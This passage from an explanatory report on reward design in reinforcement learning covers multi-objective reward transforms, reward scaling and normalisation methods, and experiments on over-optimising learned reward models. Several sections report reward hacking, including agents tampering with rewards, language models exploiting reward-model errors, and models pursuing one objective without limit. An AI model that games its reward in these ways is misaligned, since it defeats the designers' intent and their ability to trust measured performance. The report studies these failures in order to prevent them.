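| | Threshold | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Sokoban | Plain sum | 10.8 | −15.0 | −15.0 | −15.0 | −15.0 |
| | SFELLA | 10.9 | 6.0 | −10.3 | −11.1 | −11.0 |
| | Threshold | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.9 | 10.8 |

The plain sum did well only when the performance reward was small enough. SFELLA did well at every scale in Breakable Bottles and Doors but failed in Sokoban at the normal scale and above. The threshold method's scores hardly changed, because multiplying performance by a positive number doesn't affect how the method breaks ties. In Unbreakable Bottles, where mistakes are reversible, all three methods scored between about 27 and 29 at every scale.

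The threshold method's low scores in Breakable Bottles come from slow learning. After training, it performed about as well as the best of the new transforms. During training, the threshold agent sometimes stopped making progress because random exploration made every way of finishing the task look too risky. SFELLA's main advantage is therefore that it makes fewer mistakes while it learns. This matters more for a robot that has to learn in a real house than for one that trains in a simulator.

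The threshold method was also less reliable when the researchers rescaled the safety reward. Dividing that reward by 100 made all three methods fail in every task except Unbreakable Bottles. Multiplying it by 10 lowered the threshold method's score in Breakable Bottles from 1.8 to −0.2 and raised the plain sum's from 1.5 to 5.6.

Smith and colleagues ran two further tests that help explain why SFELLA worked. Its score in Breakable Bottles fell to 4.1 when they rounded the estimated safety value to the nearest whole number before transforming it, and to 1.4 when they rounded to the nearest hundred. They conclude that the agent benefits from a smooth curve, which lets it detect small improvements that a threshold hides.

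In the other test, they transformed each reward instead of the estimated totals. SFELLA then lost its advantage in Breakable Bottles and did much worse than the threshold method in Doors. The two approaches agree in the long run only when each total consists of a single reward, contrary to their argument that only the speed would differ. Ten penalties of 1 become −17 if the agent transforms each one before adding, and −22,025 if it adds first.

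### Food, drink and gold

Later experiments by the same researchers used a grid with a food tile, a drink tile and an empty tile between them. A step on the food tile adds 0.1 food and removes 0.09 drink, while a step on the drink tile adds 0.02 drink and removes 0.018 food. If the agent drinks for five steps and eats for one, both totals rise by 0.01 (ignoring the walk between the tiles). But this adds only 0.02 to their sum, whereas six steps of eating add 0.06. The agent that learned from the plain sum settled on one resource, while agents with a concave transform moved back and forth between the two.

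The researchers then added a gold tile and raised its reward in stages from 0.1 to 1.6 per step. At 1.6, the SFELLA agent spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold tile and did slightly worse on food and drink. An agent with a bounded transform that behaves identically to ELA spent only 40 steps there. It visited the gold most often when the reward was between 0.2 and 0.4, and less often at higher rewards because it needed fewer visits to get nearly all the benefit it could. A bounded transform protects the other objectives when a reward is set too high by mistake, but it also makes the agent pass up reward when the high value is justified.

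### Tests of homeostasis and sharing

Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, built eight main grid worlds to test whether agents can balance several objectives. The first ones require an agent to avoid dangerous tiles and wandering predators, to eat neither too little nor too much, or to leave enough food for more to grow. Others combine food and drink with gold, or with gold and silver, which the agent has to collect. In the last, two agents share one food tile, and each gets a cooperation score when the other eats.

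In these tests, one agent acted at random and another followed handwritten rules, for 1,000 episodes of 400 steps each. The table gives the average score per step for some of the tasks.

| Task | Random agent | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|
| Food with no limit | 0.8 | 19.9 |
| Food with a target | −88.9 | 8.3 |
| Food and drink with targets | −175.1 | 16.1 |
| Food, drink, gold and silver | −169.0 | 17.5 |
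| Food sharing | −42.5 | 20.8 |
| Sustainable food | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Neither agent learns, so the scores show only that the tasks are solvable and that incompetence lowers the score more when there are targets to miss. The most informative result is in the last row, where the agent with handwritten rules did worse than the random one on one objective. Its rules account for hunger and overeating but not enough for how food grows back. The random agent takes a while to find any food, and in the meantime the food spreads across the map.

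*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) sets a similar problem for agents that do learn. Its agent moves around a grid with several overlapping resources and has a separate internal level for each. If it stays in a place rich in one resource, that resource's level approaches its target while the others run down. As the title indicates, the paper argues for dividing such an agent into modules.

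### Language models with two objectives

A language model can face the same kind of problem without further training if each prompt includes the reward for its last action. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini this way on four tasks without maps. At each step, the model saw the full history of observations, actions and rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers. It always saw the rewards for different objectives separately, with no total. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each task.

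*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that both models largely succeeded at the simplest homeostatic task. In this task, a level changes at random by between −5 and +3 each step, averaging −1, and the model chooses how much to add. It earns 1 point per unit added but loses 10 times the distance from the target whenever the level is more than 10 away.

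The next task runs two such levels side by side. They don't affect each other, so a model could solve it by doing the first task twice. Yet both models repeatedly drove one level far past its target, often after tens of steps of sensible behaviour, and one model added more at each step than at the last. Sometimes they also stopped correcting the other level as it drifted. Once a model began to fail, it usually didn't recover, although some runs were successful to the end.

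A third task gives logarithmic rewards for two running totals that start at 110 and 120, and the model can divide ten units between them at each step. Over 100 steps, putting everything into the first total earns about 232, compared with about 337 for an even split. Both models frequently put everything into one total, even though this also incurs more than 24,000 in penalties for imbalance. An explicit hint to balance the objectives improved their performance considerably but didn't prevent every failure.

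The fourth task tests restraint with a stock of food that can grow to at most 20 units. A model that takes 5 units a step from a full stock can do so forever and collect 500 in 100 steps. One that takes the whole stock at once gets 20, then 1 a step, for a total of 119. GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up but then took too little. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, though not enough to exhaust the stock.

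Pihlakas and colleagues compare these failures to a runaway optimiser, an agent that pushes one quantity up without limit. The models behaved like one even though maximising the sum of the rewards they were shown would have required balancing their totals to avoid the penalties. The researchers suggest four explanations. Training on linearly combined rewards may have made the models tend to pursue one objective. The models may fall back on maximising without limit when they are confused, or they may be copying the pattern of their own recent actions. Long repetition may also make their behaviour more erratic, as stress, boredom or tiredness can in people. The steadily growing amounts fit more than one of these explanations, since a model that continues patterns could continue a rising series as easily as a constant one. *BioBlue* does not establish why the runaway behaviour appears only with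 several objectives.

Only the explanation based on linearly combined rewards would connect these results to neglect under a plain sum, but the experiment doesn't test it because the researchers didn't train any models. They identified many of the failures by reading logs, and ten runs are too few to estimate how often a model fails. If three out of ten runs failed, for example, the true rate could be from about 7 to 65 per cent. Both models also date from 2024 and were the small versions in their families, so much more capable models may not fail in the same way.

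### Whether the units decide the outcome

Concave transforms make behaviour depend on the designers' choice of units for each reward. The robot that used logarithms of its rewards cleaned for 5.3 hours when an hour of cleaning earned 3, but not at all when it earned 0.03. Counting rooms in hundreds instead of one by one would reduce the reward by exactly this much.

The plain sum is also sensitive to units, but only through the ratio between the rewards, so dividing the performance reward by 100 should lead to the same behaviour as multiplying the safety reward by 100. Smith and colleagues' scores show this equivalence for the sum but not for SFELLA.

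| Task | Plain sum, performance ÷ 100 | Plain sum, safety × 100 | SFELLA, performance ÷ 100 | SFELLA, safety × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 6.0 | 6.1 | 5.5 | −3.5 |
| Doors | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Sokoban | 10.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 3.8 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.3 | 27.4 | 26.8 | 18.7 |

The problem comes from the exponential, which turns a loss of 1 into 1.7 but a loss of 100 into a number with 44 digits. An agent facing such a large penalty may prefer to do nothing. Smith and colleagues accept that the scale matters and propose multiplying each objective by its own factor before transforming it. A person could choose the factors, or the agent could learn them, but the published experiments don't try this. For SFELLA, the designers would want typical totals to lie between about −3 and 3.

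### Whether one number is enough

Another objection is that separate objectives are unnecessary, because a single number can encode any trade-off that the designers can state. Each transform already ends by adding everything up into one number for the agent to maximise. A plain sum can also perform well with a well-chosen weight. With the safety reward multiplied by 100, it scored 6.1 in Breakable Bottles, close to SFELLA's best of 6.5, and matched the threshold method in Sokoban.

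Defenders can reply that designers seldom know the right weight beforehand. SFELLA got 6.5 in Breakable Bottles without one, and kept that score when the performance reward grew a hundredfold. Fixed weights also cannot express "enough". If food has a positive weight, more food always adds to the sum, and if it has a negative weight, the agent starves. Pihlakas and Pyykkö therefore compare safety objectives to the constraints in an ordinary optimisation problem, which limit the solution instead of adding to its score. In their view, many safety objectives are soft constraints, which the agent may trade away only up to a point.

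A single reward number is enough once the designers have worked out the trade-off between objectives, including how it changes as each objective's total grows. Separate objectives are a convenient way to write that trade-off down, and they let people see which objective is scoring poorly, which a single total would hide.

### What no transform protects

A transform can only balance objectives that have a reward. If the cleaning robot gets no reward for leaving the cat alone, taking the logarithm of its cleaning and watering rewards won't protect the cat. The handwritten agent that ate the food too fast failed for this reason.

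Smith and colleagues give a partial reply, arguing that if no single measure can dominate, the agent optimizes each one less strongly, so a flaw in one does less damage. They add that the measures must be somewhat uncorrelated for this to work. Their experiments don't test the idea. Suppose an image generator trains on one reward for beauty and another for matching the prompt. The second reward discourages any trick that makes a picture prettier but less faithful to the prompt. But if both reward models overrate sharp, high-contrast pictures, the generator can still raise both scores by adding contrast.

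Limits and targets also have to suit each case. In another invented example, the image generator earns more for a better score, up to a ceiling of 0.8 on every prompt. A picture of a cat can score 0.9 on its merits, so the generator has no reason to exaggerate. A picture of a crowded street can score only 0.6 on its merits, and the generator can get the remaining 0.2 only by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. On the hardest prompts, the ceiling would therefore encourage the reward hacking it was meant to prevent. Lowering the ceiling to 0.6 for every prompt would avoid this, but the generator would then have no reason to improve a mediocre picture of a cat.

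## Experiments on large rewards and unstable training

Multiplying every reward by a thousand leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can stop a neural network from learning that policy. The network stores all its estimates in the same weights, so one large correction changes many estimates at once.

### One update in a small network

A network that predicts values usually trains on squared error, ½(prediction − target)². The gradient, which determines how far each weight moves, is the error times that weight's influence on the prediction. So if the prediction is 0, a target of 1,000 moves the weights a thousand times as far as a target of 1.

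Suppose the cleaning robot's network represents the hall as (1, 0) and the kitchen as the similar pair (0.8, 0.6), because the rooms look alike. To predict a room's value, the network multiplies that room's numbers by two weights and adds the results. Both weights start at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the robot receives a target for the hall only.

| Target for the hall | New estimate for the hall | New estimate for the kitchen |
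|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 80 |

The robot's estimate for the kitchen is now 80, although it has learned nothing about that room. If moving from a corridor into the kitchen gives no reward, the corridor's next target at γ = 0.9 is 0.9 × 80 = 72. The error spreads because the network's targets are computed from its own estimates. Designers slow this spread by using an older copy of the network to compute the targets.

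In a network this simple, multiplying all the rewards by the same factor would do no harm, because every estimate and every error would grow in proportion. In deeper networks, the updates do not all grow in proportion. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that updates to the lower layers grow with the square of the target, because the error and the weights in the layers above both grow with the target.

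For example, a network multiplies an input of 1 by a lower weight of 0.5 and then by a top weight. With a target of 1 and a top weight of 1, it predicts 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, one step raises the lower weight by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, and the prediction improves to 0.55. With a target of 1,000 and a top weight of 1,000, the network predicts 500, which is also half the target. But the same step size now raises the lower weight by 0.1 × 500 × 1,000 = 50,000, and the prediction jumps to about 50 million. A step size a million times smaller would prevent this, but a network with targets of 1 would then hardly learn.

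Training on large targets can also make a network worse at learning later tasks. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict random numbers from images of handwritten digits, with a constant added to every number. The larger this constant was, the worse the networks then learned a new set of numbers, even when the new numbers averaged 0. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, but at γ = 0.99 it adds 100 to every value the network has to predict.

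### Clipping the rewards

DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, learned to play Atari games whose scores differ greatly in size. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. This limited the size of the errors, so one step size could work for all seven games tested. The agent beat earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. The 2015 version of DQN clips rewards to between −1 and 1 and also clips the errors.

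Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that clipping rewards left their agent unable to tell a large reward from a small one. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points and a pellet is worth 10, but after clipping both are worth 1. The agent therefore learns to collect rewards often rather than to get a high score. Suppose the agent eats 30 pellets under one policy, and 10 pellets and three ghosts worth 200, 400 and 800 points under another. The second policy scores 1,500 points and the first only 300, but after clipping the first earns a total reward of 30 and the second only 13.

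| Policy | Game score | Clipped score |
|---|---|---|
| Pellets only | 300 | 30 |
| Pellets and ghosts | 1,500 | 13 |

Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 can reverse the ranking of outcomes, and this matters more for safety when the clipped reward is a penalty. If a robot loses 100 for breaking a vase and can then collect two rewards of 1 behind it, the true total is −98, but the clipped total is +1 because the learning algorithm receives a penalty of only 1.

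*Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that clipping tends to work on Atari because the design of many of the games happens to suit counting rewards rather than adding up their sizes. Clipping remains common. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), for example, trains its agents on rewards clipped to −1, 0 or 1 but evaluates them on full game scores. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes clipped rewards as only partially observable, because the agent can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, even though the two can come from very different situations.

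### Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to train on the full scores without the enormous updates. Their method, Pop-Art, rescales each target Y to

(Y − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are running estimates of the targets' mean and standard deviation. It updates them before each training step:

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ² = ν − μ²

Here ν tracks the average squared target, and β sets how quickly the estimates adapt. If μ starts at 0, ν starts at 1 and β is 0.01, a target of 1,000 raises μ to 10 and σ to about 99.5. The rescaled target is then 990 / 99.5, or about 9.95. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that, however large the original target, the rescaled target never exceeds √((1 − β)/β), which is also about 9.95 here.

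But changing μ and σ would also change every estimate the network has already learned, because it converts its output g back into a value by computing σg + μ. Pop-Art corrects for this by adjusting the last layer's weights w and its constant b at the same moment:

w ← (σ_old / σ_new) w

b ← (σ_old·b + μ_old − μ_new) / σ_new

In the example, a state with a value of 2 had an output of 2 before the update. After the update, its output is (2 − 10) / 99.5 ≈ −0.08, and multiplying this output by 99.5 and adding 10 still gives a value of 2.

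Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a task in which most targets were below 1,024 but every thousandth was 65,535. Ordinary training needed such small steps to stay stable when the large target appeared that the network barely learned the small ones. Rescaling alone allowed faster learning, but errors on the small targets jumped after each large one. With both parts, the network learned quickly, and the large targets did not disrupt its other estimates. RMSprop, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, did about as badly as ordinary training.

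They then trained Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 57 Atari games. Leaving out the most extreme 5 per cent of games, the typical gradient varied between games by a factor of more than a million with full scores, almost 10,000 with clipping and less than 100 with Pop-Art. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 games, and the median difference was only 0.4 per cent. Individual games changed far more:

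| Game | Random player | Human | Clipped rewards | Full rewards with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

Without clipping, the agent began to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and moves the game to the next level. The agent trained with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy scored more over a whole game. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the unclipped agent's lower score partly to the discount rate of 0.99, which limits the agent's planning to the next dozen or so seconds, a problem that clipping had hidden.

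Pop-Art's benefit was clearer when one network learned all 57 games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), the agent with Pop-Art reached a median score of 110 per cent of human performance with reward clipping and 101 per cent without it. The same agent without Pop-Art reached about 60 per cent with clipping and close to 0 without it. When games share a network, those with large scores also produce the largest updates, much as the largest reward dominates an unweighted sum of objectives.

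Pop-Art doesn't protect against rewards that are too small. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) trained an A2C agent on Catch, a simple game, with rewards multiplied by three factors. Each score is the average of 12 training runs.

| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Random play scores near 0. The failure at 0.001 may be due to a fixed bonus for random behaviour, which would outweigh such small rewards.

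### Squashed values

Another approach is to shrink large targets with a logarithm. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, use a function called symlog in their agent DreamerV3:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

Symlog turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.91, so when the network predicts 0, the larger target produces a gradient only ten times as large. The network learns to predict the transformed target, and the inverse function converts its output back to the original scale. Unlike Pop-Art, symlog needs no running estimates.

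However, a logarithm can change which policy looks best when outcomes are uncertain. If an action returns 1,000 half the time and 0 otherwise, its expected return is 500. A network trained on the logarithmic returns learns the average of 6.91 and 0, which converts back to about 31. An agent using that estimate would choose a certain return of 50 instead.

DreamerV3's critic avoids this by predicting probabilities for a set of possible values, called bins. The bins are close together near 0 and far apart at the extremes, reaching about 485 million. If two neighbouring bins are at 402 and 1,096, a return of 1,000 is represented as a probability of about 14 per cent for the lower bin and 86 per cent for the upper, which averages 1,000. For the uncertain action, the critic learns probabilities of about 7 per cent for the lower bin, 43 per cent for the upper and 50 per cent for the bin at 0, so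 the average is correctly 500.

The critic trains on cross-entropy, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the target probabilities. For each bin, the gradient at the output is the predicted probability minus the target probability, so it lies between −1 and 1 whatever value the bin stands for.

The part of DreamerV3 that chooses actions needs a separate correction because it weighs returns against a fixed bonus for randomness. Hafner and colleagues divide returns by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, but never by less than 1. Without that floor, an agent that had found almost no reward would magnify random errors in its estimates. They also found that automatically adjusting the bonus to keep a fixed level of randomness slowed exploration when rewards were rare. DreamerV3 did better than specialised methods on more than 150 tasks with a single set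 of settings, but that result reflects the whole system, not just its scaling methods.

In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) tested different ways of assigning targets to bins. Splitting each target between two evenly spaced bins did worse than squared error when DQN learned 60 Atari games. HL-Gauss, a smoother version that spreads each target over about six bins, did better than both. It also improved peak performance by 67 per cent on a simulated robot task. The improvement disappeared when the researchers kept the bins but trained on squared error, so most of it must come from cross-entropy. HL-Gauss had no advantage over squared error in Atari games without random events. Designers also have to choose the range of the bins. If the top bin is at 10, the network can't represent a value of 1,000, which has the same effect as clipping the values.

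### How much results depend on the scale

Several papers multiplied their rewards by 0.1 to improve DDPG, an algorithm for controlling simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) varied this multiplier and found large effects that differed between tasks. On one task, the agent failed to learn at multipliers below 0.01. Layer normalisation changed the pattern of effects, which suggests that the network caused it rather than the task.

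Many policy-gradient methods now normalise returns by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that the updates then stay the same if designers multiply every reward by a positive number or add a constant. The proof assumes that the constant adds the same amount to every return, which is false if some episodes end sooner than others. In the maze example, adding 2 to every reward made staying worth more than leaving, and staying still has the higher return after normalisation.

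Normalisation can also introduce errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that normalising advantages (how much better an action did than expected) changes the direction of the gradient, and that small batches give noisy estimates of the mean and standard deviation. *K-Score* (2026) adds that running estimates become unreliable because the agent's rewards change as it improves.

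In *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), researchers trained a language model to write problem-solving programs. When they changed only how they estimated the largest attainable reward, which they used for scaling, the average pass rate fell from 97.8 to 70.4 per cent. The three runs with the new estimate had pass rates of 57.5, 55.2 and 98.5 per cent, so the best run alone would not have shown the drop.

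The choice that makes training most stable can also make the reward easier to hack. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards a language model for changes in its beliefs, and this reward is unbounded. Left unmodified, the reward produced large negative updates that could outweigh the reward for success, and squashing it removed too much information. Keeping only the positive changes gave the most stable training and the best performance. But if a belief measure rises by 2, falls by 2 and rises by 2 again, the changes add up to 2, while the positive changes add up to 4. A model could in principle earn reward by repeatedly lowering and raising the measure, much as the boat did by circling.

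### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models, doesn't use a critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one the advantage

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a group of eight gives these advantages:

| Correct answers | Correct answer, before division | Correct answer, after division | Wrong answer, before division | Wrong answer, after division |
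|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 2.65 | −0.125 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.38 | −0.875 | −2.65 |

Division enlarges the update nearly threefold when only one of eight answers is correct. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the factor reaches about ten in groups of 64 to 128 answers.

Rewards of 0 and 1,000 give the same advantages as 0 and 1, so large rewards can't destabilise training. But rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 also give the same advantages, even if the difference is only noise. If a reward model gives seven answers 0.50 and one 0.51, the last gets an advantage of 2.65. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, found that leaving out the division by the standard deviation made training more stable when rewards were nearly identical, and made little difference when they varied more.

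Dividing rewards by their standard deviation also changes the relative strength of a KL penalty if the penalty is a separate term. The standard deviation of those eight rewards is 0.0033, so dividing by it magnifies the reward about 300 times relative to the penalty. The penalty therefore gives the least protection on prompts where the reward model's scores for the answers differ least.

Even with perfectly accurate rewards, division can change which policy is best. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes how, in large groups, training no longer maximises the success rate p but

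2 arcsin √p

This gives extra weight to improvements on prompts that are very hard or very easy. If a model answers one prompt correctly 50 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent, and training can improve only one of them, the extra weight favours improving the second.

| Improvement | Gain in success rate | Gain in 2 arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, from 50% to 60% | 10 points | 0.20 |
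| Second prompt, from 1% to 5% | 4 points | 0.25 |

GRPO favours the second, although the first would produce more correct answers. Designers might want extra effort on hard prompts, but they should make that choice deliberately. The Dr. GRPO variant omits the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), this division also fails to correct an existing bias in the advantages that arises because groups of all-correct or all-wrong answers contribute nothing to training.

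When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of two, the higher reward always gets an advantage of +1 and the lower one gets −1, however large the gap between them. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies larger groups with a bonus for varied answers. With four answers per group, it predicts that this division lowers the probability at which training settles from 0.875 to 0.686. A trained model with 9 billion parameters ended at 0.695.

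### Stable training on a wrong reward

Normalisation makes rewards easier to learn from, but it uses only the observed rewards, so it doesn't correct a high reward given by mistake. If doing the task earns 1 and a faulty sensor gives 1,000 for a useless action, the useless action still has the higher reward after both are normalised.

| Method | Honest action | Useless action |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping to between −1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
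| Symlog | 0.69 | 6.91 |
| Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation | −1 | +1 |

Pop-Art also leaves the useless action with the higher value, because it preserves the values that the network learns. Clipping makes the rewards equal, but the agent will still choose the useless action if that action is rewarded more often or more reliably, as the shower was.

A wrong reward may do more harm once training is stable. In REALab, the researchers attributed the standard agent's uneven results to its very large returns. Normalising those returns might have made training steadier, but tampering would still have earned more than collecting apples. A reward model's large outputs can also destabilise a critic. Squashing them with an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) can help, but it doesn't correct the model's judgements.

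Designers can tell a numerical problem from a wrong reward by retraining the agent with every reward multiplied by the same positive number, and with temperatures, bonuses and penalties scaled to match. This doesn't change the best policy, so if the agent's behaviour changes consistently over several runs, the cause is probably numerical. If a boat circles the lagoon at every reward scale, its reward is wrong.

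## Experiments on over-optimising a learned reward model

Even a reward model that is accurate on average tends to overrate the answers it scores highest, because selecting for high scores also selects for large errors. In the earlier example with independent, normally distributed errors, half of any increase in observed reward was error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for such errors. When the observed reward rises by 1, the true reward rises on average by

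Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

If the variances are 4 and 1, true reward gets 80 per cent of the increase, and the rest is error.

This share can't be negative, so errors of this kind make training less useful than it looks but don't make the answers worse. True reward can fall if independent errors have heavy tails, as Kwa and colleagues showed, or if the errors depend on the kind of answer. Gao and colleagues think the second cause was the main one in their experiments, because training moves the language model towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, as with the padded answers in the first section. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a reward model compresses many human concerns into one number, and that this compression best preserves easily detected traits such as length. A language model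 can often produce those traits more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would be expensive because each measurement needs many judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

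They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. A larger β means over-optimisation begins sooner.

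The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5. The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching this peak means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The table also assumes that the small reward model's own score rises as 1.2d.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | Small reward model's score | Gold score |
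|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.42 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.28 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 3.00 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.80 | 1.16 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers instead of 100 raises the observed reward by two-thirds but slightly lowers the true reward. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

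The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak score is about 1.48, at a KL divergence of about 55. The best-of-n peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25. These values are also invented, but in the experiments too, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n and reached a higher peak. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be quite wrong for the other.

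Larger reward models had a smaller β, which made over-optimisation milder. Using a larger language model didn't make over-optimisation worse. A model with 6 billion parameters improved less than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

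Gao and colleagues also use the formula to predict the effect of collecting fresh human feedback during training and building a new reward model each time. If the constants stay the same and training is split into k equal stages, the final gold score would rise by βd ln k. In the example above, four stages would raise the score at d = 10 from 1.4 to 4.2. They did not test this prediction.

The gold model is also a reward model, and it can score a wrong answer above the right one. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", it gave "A sponge" a score of 0.48 and an answer about potholes damaging vehicles a score of 0.55. The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one, so it does not measure the large model's own errors about what people want.

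### How much optimisation the data can support

More human comparisons delay over-optimisation, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't. The researchers found no simple formula for the effect of data.

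Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large pool of answers whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of the pool is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that a policy with a KL divergence of at most K, based on M comparisons, can't improve true reward by more than

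σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

If p is 0.01 and there are 10,000 comparisons, the second term in the brackets is 5.3 and the largest possible gain is about 3.3σ. With 100,000 comparisons, these figures rise to 7.6 and 3.9σ. Ten times as much data therefore justifies raising the KL budget by only about 2.3, because a larger increase can't raise the guaranteed maximum. This result limits the possible gain but doesn't explain why true reward falls. The construction uses an ideal reward model whose scores are right on average, so optimising it harder does no harm.

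To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score that each reward model could reach with best-of-n. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference from √(ln M).

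The experiment always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest data set covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model, and training would use up KL divergence differently.

### When large rewards upset the critic

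Large learned rewards can also destabilise training. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, using PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm with a critic. Their reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test pairs. When they trained on its raw scores, the observed reward kept rising while the answers got worse. One model, asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, wrote of "enchanting architectural mosaics". Another, asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, described the beaches at length but never compared the prices.

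The critic learns by squared error, so large and variable rewards also made its estimates less reliable. Fu and colleagues think this led to overly aggressive updates to the policy. Their remedy is to train on

1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

where r is the reward model's score for the new answer and r_ref is its score for the starting model's answer to the same prompt. This is a sigmoid, which always lies between 0 and 1. It equals the probability, according to the reward model, that the new answer is better than the reference answer.

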